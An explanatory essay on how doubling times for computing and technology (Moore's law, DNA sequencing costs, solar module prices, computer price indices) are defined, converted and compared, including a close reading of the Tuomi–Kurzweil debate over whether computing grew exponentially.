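# Comparing doubling-time estimates for computing and technology

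## What is a doubling time, and when can two be compared?

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. People who write about technology use it to express the pace of improvement as one number. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on the most economical computer chips had doubled about every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to about every two years. Researchers have since published doubling times for many other quantities, including the speed of computers, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. Their figures range from a few months to several years. Some of these figures conflict, but many that seem to conflict measure different things.

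In a 2020 post on the efficiency of AI training, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, listed three doubling times as efficiency trends that readers could compare across fields: 10 months for DNA sequencing, six years for solar energy and two years for transistor density (transistors are the switches that make up a chip). It isn't obvious what is being compared. Sequencing is a service with a price. "Solar energy" might mean the price of panels, of whole installations or of electricity. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of area, which doesn't involve price.

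### Converting one rate into another

Write the quantity as N(t) = N₀·e^(gt), with t in years. The number g is the growth rate: the change per year in the natural logarithm of the quantity. N has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

For a falling quantity, such as a price, g is negative, and the formula gives the halving time as a negative number. Saying that a price halves every two years is the same as saying that the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years.

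A quantity with a doubling time of 8 months, or two thirds of a year, has a growth rate of 0.693 / 0.667 = 1.04 per year. It grows by a factor of e^1.04 = 2.83 each year, which is an increase of 183%, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. If the quantity is an amount per dollar, the price of a fixed amount falls by 65% a year. These are all ways of stating the same rate, and publications use all of them.

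| Doubling time | Growth rate g | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly fall in the matching price | Factor per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.04 | 2.83 | 0.45 | 65% | 33,000 |
| 10 months | 0.83 | 2.30 | 0.36 | 56% | 4,100 |
| 12 months | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 18 months | 0.46 | 1.59 | 0.20 | 37% | 100 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 29% | 32 |
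| 3 years | 0.23 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 21% | 10 |
| 6 years | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 11% | 3.2 |

A rate of "65% a year" may mean a yearly increase of 65% or a continuous growth rate g of 0.65. The difference hardly matters at slow rates but is large at fast ones. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) infers rates for 1,757 fields from patent data. The slowest, 1.9% a year, gives a doubling time of about 37 years on either reading. The fastest, 228.8%, gives 7 months if it is a yearly increase and under 4 months if it is g. Directly measured rates are less extreme. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites a range of 3% to 65% a year across 28 technologies, but even there the top rate gives 17 months as a yearly increase and 13 months as g.

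Small differences in doubling time turn into very large differences in level. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi calculated the effect over the four decades for which people often claim that Moore's law has held. A one-year doubling time gives 40 doublings in that span and a three-year doubling time gives about 13, so the faster path ends with roughly 100 million times as many transistors per chip.

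### What a claim has to state

A growth rate's only unit is "per year", whatever quantity is growing. OpenAI could therefore put DNA and solar panels in one sentence, but a reader can't tell from the rates alone that the quantities differ. Readers can compare two doubling times only if each is reported with its metric, the things held fixed, the items sampled, the period, the fitting method and the uncertainty.

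The metric is the quantity the author counts and the unit it is counted per, such as components per unit of area. A single physical change can have two doubling times, depending on the metric. Moore reported in 1975 that the lines on chips, and the gaps between them, had shrunk to about a fifth of their 1961 size, so line width had halved about every six years. Because components are laid out in two dimensions, the number that fit on a given area grew with the square of the shrinkage, about 25-fold, and doubled about every three years.

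One remedy is to state every trend as a change in cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) recommends restating Moore's law as an exponential fall in cost over time, because that form applies to any technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, likewise restricted their study of 53 technologies to unit cost. Their data show that the rates can differ widely. The price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years, the cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled, and the price of a watt of solar module capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. They caution that the other parts of a solar installation have not become cheaper as fast as the modules. A halving time for solar modules is therefore not a halving time for solar electricity.

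To be comparable, two estimates must also hold the same things fixed, and for prices one of these is the value of money. The 2,330-fold fall is in 2013 dollars and gives a halving time of 5.1 years. Farmer and Lafond also report prices unadjusted for inflation, $256 a watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, which give a halving time of 6.9 years. The usual DNA series is also unadjusted, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) states.

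Quality also affects whether two doubling times can be compared. The DNA series comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracks production costs at the sequencing centres it funds and publishes them per million bases (the "letters" of DNA) and per human-sized genome. Newer machines read DNA in shorter fragments, so a laboratory has to read the genome more times to piece it together. NHGRI assumes 6 times for the old method and 30 times for the new method with the shortest fragments. On those assumptions, the cost per million bases has fallen by a factor five times as large as the factor for the cost per genome, although both are calculated from the same production costs.

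The choice of denominator sometimes makes little difference. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) uses 71 performance metrics in 28 fields, some per dollar and some per unit of volume or another constraint, and reports similar yearly rates of improvement whichever constraint the metric uses. This suggests that a rate per dollar can be compared with a rate per litre, but it doesn't settle how inflation or changes in quality affect the comparison.

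The items sampled might be the best available at each date (the frontier), the average, or the best-selling. For chips, this choice is linked to the date an author assigns to each item. Tuomi's example is a 16-kilobit memory chip, which belongs in 1976 if dated by when it became available, and perhaps in 1983 if dated by when it shipped in the largest numbers. If every chip had the same seven-year lag, either convention would give the same doubling time, but mixing the two can distort it. For example, if chip capacity doubles every two years for twenty years, it doubles ten times. An author who dates the first chip by its peak sales, seven years late, and the last by its launch would fit those ten doublings into thirteen years and get a doubling time of under 16 months.

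A halving time depends on the period it covers, as the cost of DNA sequencing shows. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the NHGRI figures, puts the cost of a genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, which is a halving about every 14 months. A newspaper passage quoted in *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, gives costs of $8.9 million in July 2007 and $10,500 four years later. The cost therefore halved about every 20 months before July 2007, every 5 months over the next four years, and about every 30 months after that, so the 14-month average doesn't describe any of the three periods. The cost fell faster in the middle period because the sequencing centres moved to a new generation of machines, and NHGRI's data switch to those machines in January 2008.

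This may also explain OpenAI's 10-month figure. The halving time from September 2001 is 9 months if the period ends in July 2011 and 14 months if it ends in 2022, so some end date in between would give 10 months. The post doesn't state the period, so this is a guess.

The fitting method determines how much each observation counts. Farmer and Lafond describe two ways of estimating a trend from noisy yearly costs. Regression fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the costs and assumes that one year's deviation from the line does not affect the next year's. A random walk with drift treats deviations as permanent, so next year's log cost is this year's plus a constant drift and fresh noise. The natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last observations because the ones in between cancel out. The DNA halving times above also use only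 the first and last observations, so an unusual price at either end would distort them. Farmer and Lafond nonetheless found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

Finally, a doubling time estimated from a short series is uncertain, and many of the series in Farmer and Lafond's data have only 15 or 20 points. Suppose a quantity grows at a measured rate of 0.35 a year, a doubling time of two years, and the yearly changes scatter around this rate with a standard deviation of 0.2. With sixteen yearly changes, the standard error of the average is 0.2 / √16 = 0.05. Two standard errors either way gives a g of 0.25 to 0.45, or a doubling time of 18 to 33 months. This range is lopsided because T is inversely proportional to g, so a single "plus or minus" figure would misstate it. Scatter also doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Hernandez and Brown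 (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, that their headline 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if the designers of the original system had stopped training it earlier.

### Transistors per chip against operations per dollar

Doubling times are hardest to keep apart when they share a name and a number. Moore's law, for example, is used for a two-year doubling of four different quantities. OpenAI's list gives two years for transistor density, but a footnote to the same post defines Moore's law as a two-year doubling time of dollars per FLOP (one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Read literally, that means the price doubles, but OpenAI must mean that it halves. NHGRI plots its DNA costs against a Moore's law of "compute power" that doubles every two years, and DataHub describes the law as a doubling of transistors per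 chip.

A little algebra shows when transistors per chip and operations per dollar really do share a doubling time. Take speed, in operations per second, and ignore every cost except the chip:

speed per dollar = transistors per chip × speed per transistor ÷ price per chip.

When quantities are multiplied, their continuous growth rates add, and when one is divided by another, the rates subtract. Speed per dollar is transistors per chip times speed per transistor, divided by the price of the chip. If transistors per chip double every two years (a growth rate of 0.347 per year) and the other two terms stay constant, speed per dollar also doubles every two years. If the price of the chip also rises at a rate of 0.10 per year, the doubling time becomes 34 months. If the price is steady but speed per transistor doubles every six years, it becomes 18 months. The two most popular versions of Moore's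 law, with doubling times of 24 and 18 months, therefore differ only by a factor that doubles once in six years, which would be easy to miss.

Speed per transistor sometimes rises and sometimes falls. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a new version with 19 million. The additional transistors were on-chip memory, which keeps a processor supplied with data but does no arithmetic. A chart of transistor counts would show this as more than a doubling within a few months.

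The two metrics also differ in the dates they require. A chip's transistor count doesn't change after launch, so the launch date is enough. Tuomi points out that a chip typically sells for about a decade while its cost and price change radically. A figure for operations per dollar therefore means little without a date of sale. If the dollars buy a whole computer, the figure also depends on memory, storage and software.

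Operations per dollar may still double every two years. Tuomi thinks the popular versions of Moore's law misrepresent Moore, but he grants that any of them might be empirically right. The evidence has to come from price data, though, not from a chart of transistor counts.

### Why two figures disagree

When two published doubling times differ, it is usually for one of three reasons. One is that they measure different quantities, such as transistors and operations per dollar. Both can then be correct, and averaging them is meaningless.

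Two estimates may also differ because they measure the same quantity on different samples or over different periods. Tuomi's trend lines for the number of transistors on Intel's processors give a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the arrival of the 80386 family, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Each can be accurate for its own period, so a forecaster has to judge which period the future will resemble, and fitting the trend lines more closely to the data won't settle that.

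The difference may also be statistical error. Two teams could estimate doubling times of 18 and 30 months from equally noisy samples of one steady trend, as the range worked out earlier shows. This is the only case in which more data of the same kind brings the estimates together.

Some published doubling times are simply mistakes. In *More on Moore's Law*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Brenner (2001) pointed to a chart of Intel processors that the magazine had printed the year before. The line on the chart doubled about every 26 months, but the caption described it as growing by a factor of four every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. The same article used a rate for memory chips equivalent to doubling every 20 months. That difference is not an error, since memory chips have grown faster than processors. Someone collecting all three doubling times from the article would include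 the 18-month figure, which had no support.

Some of the rankings in OpenAI's list remain valid after this sorting. DNA sequencing and solar modules can be compared because both trends measure prices, and the gap between them is too wide for any choice of period or dollars to close. Genome costs have halved every 5 to 30 months, depending on the years, and module prices every five to seven years. The ranking of DNA sequencing against transistors is much less secure because it compares a price with a count and depends on the dates. Since July 2011, the cost of a genome has halved only about every 30 months, which is slower than the two years OpenAI gives for transistor density.

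## Why does Moore's law have several doubling times?

Writers have used "Moore's law" for doubling times of one year, 18 months, two years and three years. Most began as reasonable estimates for one metric and became wrong when people applied them to another. Gordon Moore changed the metric himself between 1965 and 1975, and later writers changed it again.

### Components on the cheapest chip

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that putting many components on one piece of silicon would become the cheap way to build electronics. A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. Beyond some point, more of the finished chips are defective and the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965, and Moore wrote that it had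 roughly doubled every year. Ten more years at that rate would take it to 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had two kinds of evidence, which imply different rates. The first was a set of cost curves. Tuomi reads the number of components per chip with the lowest cost per component as about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and Moore expected about 1,000 in 1970, which implies a doubling every 14 to 16 months. The second was a plot of actual chips, which began with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a circuit of about 60 components that Moore's employer, Fairchild Semiconductor, was about to launch. The count on that plot doubles every year, and extending it gives Moore's forecast of 65,000 components in 1975. Reaching 65,000 from 1,000 in 1970 would have required a doubling every 10 months.

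Moore treated the two as one trend because he thought the most complex chip on sale would never be much more complex than the cheapest. He explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that costs rise so steeply beyond the cheapest level of complexity that nobody would go far past it.

The 1965 paper also implies an 18-month figure. Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months. The match with the popular 18-month version of the law is probably a coincidence, since Moore traces that version to a colleague's estimate of a different quantity.

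### The most complex chip, and what drove it

Ten years later, Moore (1975) reviewed the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He now plotted the number of components on the most complex chips and examined why it had grown. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first transistor of this type, made in 1959, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32-fold, which together gave a 640-fold increase. (The 25-fold gain mentioned earlier runs from 1961. Moore took the 32 from a trend line that he extended back to 1959.) Annual doubling for 16 years would have given an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip on wiring and on isolating components from each other.

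The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
| Circuit cleverness | 100 | 6.6 | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| All three | 64,000 | 16 | 0.69 | 1 year |

The annual doubling combined three much slower trends, and any of them could stop without the others. Moore thought the gains from cleverness were about to end. His newest example was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory chip whose storage cells sit directly side by side, which left almost no wasted space to remove. He expected one more factor of four from cleverness and saw no reason for the other two trends to slow.

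Chip area and finer lines alone have a combined growth rate of 0.40 per year, which is a doubling every 21 months, but Moore forecast a doubling about every two years. He explained in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that he had rounded the share of cleverness to half of the total, and halving the growth rate of a one-year doubling gives a two-year doubling. In his 1995 paper he put the share of chip area and finer lines at "more like 60 percent", which gives 20 months, and wrote that a line drawn at the unrounded rate would have matched the next twenty years better.

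Moore also got the timing wrong. He expected annual doubling to last until about 1980 because he knew that Intel had larger CCD memories on the way. The remaining factor of four, spread over five years and added to the other two trends, would have been almost exactly enough to keep the count doubling every year. But stray radiation from the chips' own packaging erased bits in CCD memories, and Intel never sold the larger ones, so the slope changed at once. A forecast that doubles every year until 1980 ends up nearly six times higher than one that switches to two-year doubling in 1975, and it stays that much too high afterwards.

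### The missing 64,000-component chip

The factor of 100 for cleverness depends on a chip with about 64,000 components, which may not have existed. Tuomi points out that the CCD at the end of Moore's plot stored 16,384 bits, and that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but then calculated as if it had about 64,000. The 1975 paper partly supports this, because Moore's statement that complexity "should have increased about 65,000-fold" under annual doubling is a prediction, not a count.

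The disputed component count changes the doubling time since 1959 by only a month or two. In 1995 Moore counted two components per bit, which gave the chip 32,000 components instead of 64,000. That count leaves a factor of about 50 for cleverness and gives a doubling time of 13 months instead of 12. Counting only one component per bit leaves a factor of about 26 and gives a doubling time of 14 months. The dispute doesn't affect the forecast growth rate for later years, which depends on chip area and finer lines. But starting from 32,000 components instead of 64,000 delays every later milestone by one doubling, or about two years.

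Tuomi's other objection is harder to answer. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, and this CCD probably never was that chip, since Intel sold it for only a few months. Intel's 8080 processor, which Tuomi dates to the same year, had 4,500 transistors. By 1979 Moore was calling his curve a limit. He plotted Intel's chips of 1977 and 1978 beneath it, and most had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components that the limit allowed. A forecaster who used the curve for a typical chip would have overestimated its component count at least tenfold, even if the curve was exactly right about the frontier.

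### Eighteen months, for performance

In a 2003 speech, Moore told chip engineers, "I never said 18 months" (Moore 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). He had said one year and then two. The 18 months came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, who applied the two-year rule to processor performance and concluded that performance would grow somewhat faster than the number of components. Moore also credited House in an interview with Engineer Live. In 1997, however, Moore had used the number himself, when he expected performance to double every 18 to 24 months.

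House reasoned that processors were gaining transistors and also running at higher clock speeds (the clock sets how many steps a processor takes per second). Tuomi doubts that this explains the figure, because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But a slow rise is enough to explain it. By Tuomi's account, the clock speed of desktop computers grew about four-fold in their first decade, or doubled every five years. Adding that growth rate (0.14) to the rate for a two-year doubling (0.35) gives 0.49, or a doubling every 17 months, so House's figure follows from his premises.

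The 18-month estimate rests on a weak premise, that performance grows in proportion to transistors multiplied by clock speed. Tuomi's data on Intel processors suggest that it didn't, at least when performance is measured in instructions per second. Instructions per second grew about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling roughly every three years. Moore's plot of Intel's processors from 1971 to 2003 shows a doubling about every 20 months. The two series cover different years, and a count of instructions ignores how much data each instruction handles, so neither refutes the other. The 18 months was a derived estimate that needed checking against measured performance.

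### Eighteen months, for everything

By the late 1990s, people had begun applying the doubling time to whole computers, and then to prices. Tuomi cites Bill Gates for a doubling of processing power on a chip every 18 months, Al Gore for a doubling of computing power, and the economist Robert Gordon for a halving of the price of computing power. Applying a chip's doubling time to a whole computer assumes that memory, storage and software keep pace with the processor, and applying it to prices also assumes that buyers pay the same amount for each faster machine.

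Suppose a job spends half its time on the processor and half waiting for memory. If processor speed doubles every 18 months and memory speed doesn't change, the processor is four times as fast after three years. The job then takes 62.5% of its original time, so it runs 1.6 times as fast. At that average rate, the job's speed would double only every 4.4 years.

Some writers kept the 18-month doubling time but applied it to transistors per square inch. That metric leaves out growth in chip area, which Moore had counted separately. In his 1975 breakdown, once gains from cleverer design ran out, density would rise only through finer lines, doubling about every three years. The 18-month density version attributed to him is therefore about twice as fast as his breakdown implies.

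### How the versions spread

In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the 1975 graph in *Science* and in simplified form in *Scientific American*. Moore's label had limited the graph to "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's label in *Science* referred only to circuit complexity. A general reader could not tell from the graph that it showed a frontier, or that it had no points for 1965 to 1968 because no chip sold in those years had come close to the line.

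The chip industry added to the confusion. According to Tuomi, Intel said on its website in April 2002 that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months. The 2001 edition of the industry's joint technology roadmap also defined Moore's law that way, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. *Extending Moore's Law*, a US government web page, says Moore predicted in 1965 that "computer processing power, or the number of transistors" would double every 18 months, as if the two were the same.

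In a 2003 speech, Moore gave five doubling times: one year for components on the most complex chips until 1975, two years after that, 18 months for House's estimate of performance, 20 months for the performance Moore had plotted, and three years for the density gained from finer lines. They are compatible because each describes a different metric or period. In its report on the speech, the trade publication eWeek applied House's 18 months to the number of transistors and said Moore had made his revision in 1985 instead of 1975.

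In the *Physics Today* chart that Brenner criticised, the line has a doubling time of 26 months, but the caption gives 18 months. Over the roughly 26 years on the chart, the line's rate produces 12 doublings and the caption's about 17, so the caption implied some 40 times more growth. The caption's rate is close to the one the same article gave for memory chips. Perhaps someone applied a rule of thumb for memory to processors, but this is a guess.

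Brenner made mistakes of his own. He wrote that 18 months had been correct from the mid-1970s and had stopped being valid by the end of the 1980s, but he gave no data for the early part of that period, and Tuomi's trend for the first decade of Intel's processors is 22 months. Brenner's transistor counts for the 1980s, which rise from about 29,000 to 1.2 million, give a doubling time of 22 months too. He also converted a forecast of 24-fold growth in a decade into a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The correct figure is 2.2 years, and doubling every 2.5 years would give only 16-fold growth.

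Tuomi goes much further and concludes that the data never fit any version of the law. To reduce confusion over the name, computer scientists have proposed keeping "Moore's law" for the number of components on a chip and calling everything else exponential growth. They also distinguish three levels of growth: the chip, the computer system built around it, and users' adoption of new systems. Growth at one level doesn't guarantee growth at the next, since a system may not supply data fast enough for a faster chip, and few people may buy a faster system.

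The separation became more important in the early 2000s, when heat stopped clock speeds from rising much further. House had shortened the doubling time from 24 months to 18 by assuming a faster clock. With a constant clock speed, the same reasoning gives 24 months for performance, and only if programs can divide their work among the multiple processors that chip makers began to put on each chip.

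## Do the conflicting figures show that computing did not grow exponentially?

Tuomi thought so, writing in 2002 that no end to Moore's law was in sight "simply because it never accurately described developments in microelectronics". In a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), he used the same argument against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies such as computing improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that the two would debate the law at a conference, and Kurzweil also replied in writing.

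Tuomi argues that the data don't fit any of the popular versions of Moore's law, and that the definitions are loose enough for supporters to pick whatever evidence suits them. He concludes that the chip industry never followed an exponential trend. Kurzweil replied that the doubling time depends on what is measured and that Tuomi was comparing "apples to watermelons".

Kurzweil's logical point is sound, because trends in different metrics can all be exponential and still have different doubling times. Conflicting doubling times are therefore not evidence against exponential growth, but they don't support it either. They are averages, and only the individual series can show whether any of the rates held steady.

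### Transistor counts

Tuomi's simplest test starts from Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,250 transistors. If the count had doubled every 18 months, a processor in 2000 would have had about 1.5 billion. The Pentium 4 had 42 million, so the popular 18-month version overestimates the count by a factor of 35. Doubling every two years gives 52 million for 2000, 10 million too many. It also gives 18 million for 1997, when the Pentium II had 7.5 million.

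Tuomi reports these gaps as missing transistors and percentages, which makes the two-year version look worse than it is. The count doubled 14.2 times in 29 years, or once every 24.5 months. A two-year doubling starting in 1971 would have reached the actual 2000 count about seven months early and the actual 1997 count two and a half years early. The 24.5-month average is close to the 26-month doubling time of the line on the chart that Brenner criticised.

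The growth rate was far from constant. Growth slows across Tuomi's trend lines, which have doubling times of 22, 33 and 54 months. The transistor count then rose 5.6-fold in about three years between the Pentium II and the Pentium 4, doubling every 14 or 15 months. Some of this unevenness arose because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. The Pentium Pro and Pentium II had memory on separate chips in the same package, so a count of the processor chip left that memory out. By the Pentium 4, the memory was on the processor chip and, according to Tuomi, made up most of its transistors. A count for the whole package would probably have risen more smoothly.

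On a chart with a logarithmic axis, growth at a constant rate gives a straight line. Several straight segments with different slopes, and jumps between them, can look much like a single line from a distance because the total rise is so large. Such a chart shows that the count grew by huge factors, but it doesn't give a rate that a forecaster can rely on for the next few years. Over five years, the count would grow 5.5-fold at the average doubling time of 24.5 months, 2.2-fold at Tuomi's slowest rate, and about 18-fold at the rate after 1997.

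### Slower versions of the same processor

Tuomi measures performance in instructions per second, which doubled only about every three years on his trend line. He notes that the line fits poorly for the 80386 and 80486 families. Intel sold the 80386 in at least ten versions, some designed for speed and others for low power use or low cost.

Kurzweil would leave out the weaker processors. This is reasonable if the claim is about the fastest chips, because including weaker ones can make growth look slower. Suppose a maker's fastest chip doubles in speed every two years, so that it is 32 times as fast after ten. At the start the maker sells only its fastest chip, but by the end it also sells a cheap version with a quarter of the speed. The average of the two on a logarithmic scale is half the speed of the fastest, so a trend based on all the chips rises only 16-fold and doubles every 2.5 years.

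Leaving out the slower chips doesn't remove all the irregularity, though. Tuomi's data show no increase in the fastest chips' instructions per second for about three and a half years after Intel introduced the 80286 in 1982. At the 20-month doubling time that Moore plotted for Intel's processors, instructions per second would have doubled about twice over that period.

The exclusion also makes sense only for some metrics. A slower processor may be the cheapest way to buy computation, in which case a trend in price-performance has to include it. Kurzweil's figure for the price of a transistor is an average over all kinds of chips, including slow ones. He can take speed from the fastest chips and price from the average, but multiplying the two gives a rate that doesn't describe any particular chip.

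### The price of computing

Tuomi's data is most extensive on price, which is also where he makes his worst mistake. He collects studies of quality-adjusted prices, which try to track what a computer of constant quality costs. Most studies of mainframes from the 1950s to the 1980s found that these prices fell by 14% to 27% a year, and two studies of personal computers in the 1980s found yearly falls of 28% and 30%.

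Kurzweil accepts price declines of 14% to 22% a year as exponential, and they may well be. But at those rates, prices halve every 2.8 to 4.7 years. Over a decade this makes computing 4 to 12 times cheaper, while halving every year would make it 1,000 times cheaper. Kurzweil therefore concedes Tuomi's factual point that the price of whole computers fell much more slowly than it would under the popular law.

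Tuomi makes the decline look even slower by miscalculating halving times. He converts yearly falls of 20% and 30% into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for a quantity that rises by 20% or 30% a year. A price that falls 20% a year is at 80% of its original level after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three, so it halves in about 37 months. A price that falls 30% a year halves in about 23 months.

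The same mistake affects his most recent evidence. He cites estimates for desktop computers by the economist Ernst Berndt and two colleagues, and a much lower estimate by Ariel Pakes for personal computers in the late 1990s. He also cites Bruce Grimm's price indices for chips without converting them into halving times.

| Quality-adjusted price | Yearly fall | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
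|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 (Berndt) | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 (Berndt) | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 (Berndt) | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 (Pakes) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |
| Memory chips, 1974–1979 (Grimm) | 41% | – | 16 months |
| Memory chips, 1980–1985 (Grimm) | 37% | – | 18 months |
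| Memory chips, 1986–1996 (Grimm) | 19% | – | 39 months |
| Microprocessors, 1985–1996 (Grimm) | 35% | – | 19 months |

Tuomi concludes that the evidence does not support a halving every 18 months. On Berndt's figures, the price of a desktop computer halved every 16 months in the late 1990s, which is faster than the rate he rejects. If the percentages are continuous growth rates instead of yearly falls, the figure is 20 months, still less than Tuomi's 24. This correction doesn't establish the 18-month rate, since Pakes's estimate for nearly the same years is 45 months, but it means that Tuomi's evidence for the late 1990s doesn't settle the question.

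The evidence better supports his claim that the rate varied. Desktop prices fell faster and faster, while memory prices fell more slowly after 1985 than before. Microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35% a year, but by 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. Kurzweil's accelerating returns would explain the desktop prices but not the memory prices.

The complaint about apples and watermelons is partly justified here. Tuomi judges the price of "computing power" partly by the price of whole personal computers, which include a screen, a keyboard and a disk drive. If chips make up 30% of a computer's cost and get 40% cheaper in a year, while everything else gets 10% cheaper, the whole computer gets 19% cheaper. At that rate its price would halve in 39 months, compared with 16 months for the chips. But the claim that computers halve in price every 18 months is about whole computers, so Tuomi is right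 to test it on them.

Kurzweil also objects to hedonic prices, which use a regression on features such as speed and memory to estimate the price change at constant quality. Tuomi himself cites Pakes's criticism that such models miss the gain from products that expand what people can do, such as the first computers that could connect to the internet. The true price would then fall faster than the index shows. But the index can also overstate the fall. Tuomi quotes Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz Pentium with Windows 95 than on an older 60-megahertz machine with Windows 3.1. A hedonic index would count the faster processor as an improvement, even though those tasks took Moore longer.

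Computer prices must be adjusted for quality to show how much computing has improved. The unadjusted median price of a desktop computer roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990 and was back near its 1978 level in 1999. Someone who rejects hedonic prices needs another way to hold quality constant, such as measuring how fast machines perform set tasks. Nordhaus did this in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* and found much larger price declines than the official statistics report. This supports Kurzweil's suspicion that the usual indices understate progress.

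Neither Kurzweil nor Tuomi can rely heavily on these indices. If they are unreliable, Kurzweil can't cite them as evidence of exponential decline. Tuomi uses them to reject the 18-month version, but he weakens that argument by then saying that nobody knows how quality-adjusted prices have changed in recent decades.

### Kurzweil's own figures

Kurzweil gives four doubling times, ranging from just over 10 months to about 20, and they don't all measure the same kind of thing.

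| Kurzweil's quantity | What kind of quantity it is | Doubling or halving time | Growth rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given instruction rate | Price of performance | 36 years ÷ 22 = 20 months | 0.42 |
| Price of a transistor | Price of a component | 1.6 years = 19 months | 0.43 |
| Price of a transistor, adjusted for clock speed | Price of a component times its speed | About 12 months | 0.69 |
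| All transistor cycles shipped | Volume times speed | 10.4 months | 0.80 |

The cost of an instruction rate is the measure closest to the popular law's claim about computing power per dollar. Kurzweil's figure has it halving 22 times in 36 years, which makes it about 4 million times cheaper. Halving every 18 months would have produced 24 halvings and a quarter of that price, so Kurzweil's rate is slightly slower than the popular version.

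The transistor price looks reliable as an average. Moore divides the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors shipped, and gets about a ten-millionth of a dollar around 2005. A halving time of 1.6 years implies a price of about 60 cents 36 years earlier. That halving time is equivalent to a fall of 35% a year, the same rate as Grimm's microprocessor index, although that index covers only 1985 to 1996.

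Kurzweil gets from a halving time of 19 months to one of 12 by multiplying in clock speed. The two growth rates differ by 0.26 a year, so clock speed would have had to double about every 2.7 years. That rate fits only part of the record. In the desktop computer's first decade, clock speed doubled only about every five years, which would give a combined halving time of 14 or 15 months. From 1986 to 1995, according to Tuomi's data, it rose a little under tenfold, doubling roughly every three years.

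The larger problem is the unit, since a transistor cycle is one transistor present for one tick of the clock, whether or not it does anything useful. Tuomi notes that the Intel 8088, the processor in the first IBM PC, needed on average 12 cycles to execute one instruction, while the processors of 2002 could execute three or more instructions per cycle. Instructions per cycle therefore rose about 36-fold, while the number of transistors on a processor rose more than a thousandfold, with many of the added transistors used for memory.

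Kurzweil's own figures contain the same gap. At one halving a year, the price of transistor cycles would have halved 36 times in 36 years, but the cost of a given instruction rate halved only 22 times. That difference of 14 halvings means a buyer would end up paying for some 16,000 times as many transistor cycles per instruction. Some of those extra cycles did useful work, because later instructions handle more data and programs need the memory. But 12 months is not a valid doubling time for computing power per dollar, which Kurzweil directly estimates at 20 months.

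The 10.4-month figure covers everything the industry sold, so it partly reflects people buying more chips. Moore says the industry's revenue grew a hundredfold during Intel's existence, which is a growth rate of 0.13 a year over the 36 years of his chart, from 1968 to 2004. Shipments equal revenue divided by price, and price fell at a rate of 0.43, so shipments grew at about 0.13 + 0.43 = 0.56. Adding 0.26 for clock speed gives 0.82, or a doubling every 10 months. Kurzweil's shortest doubling time can therefore be rebuilt almost exactly from his transistor price, his clock speed and the growth of the market, so it adds no independent evidence. If buyers had spent the same amount on chips every year since 1968, with the same changes in price and speed, the doubling time would have been about 12 months.

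The growth rate for volume wasn't constant either. Moore reports that for a time in the 1970s, the total number of transistors ever made was more than doubling each year, and that growth has slowed since. He estimated that the industry made one transistor for every ant on Earth in the early 1990s and about a hundred per ant by 2005. That implies a doubling about every two years, though he meant the ants as an illustration, not a measurement.

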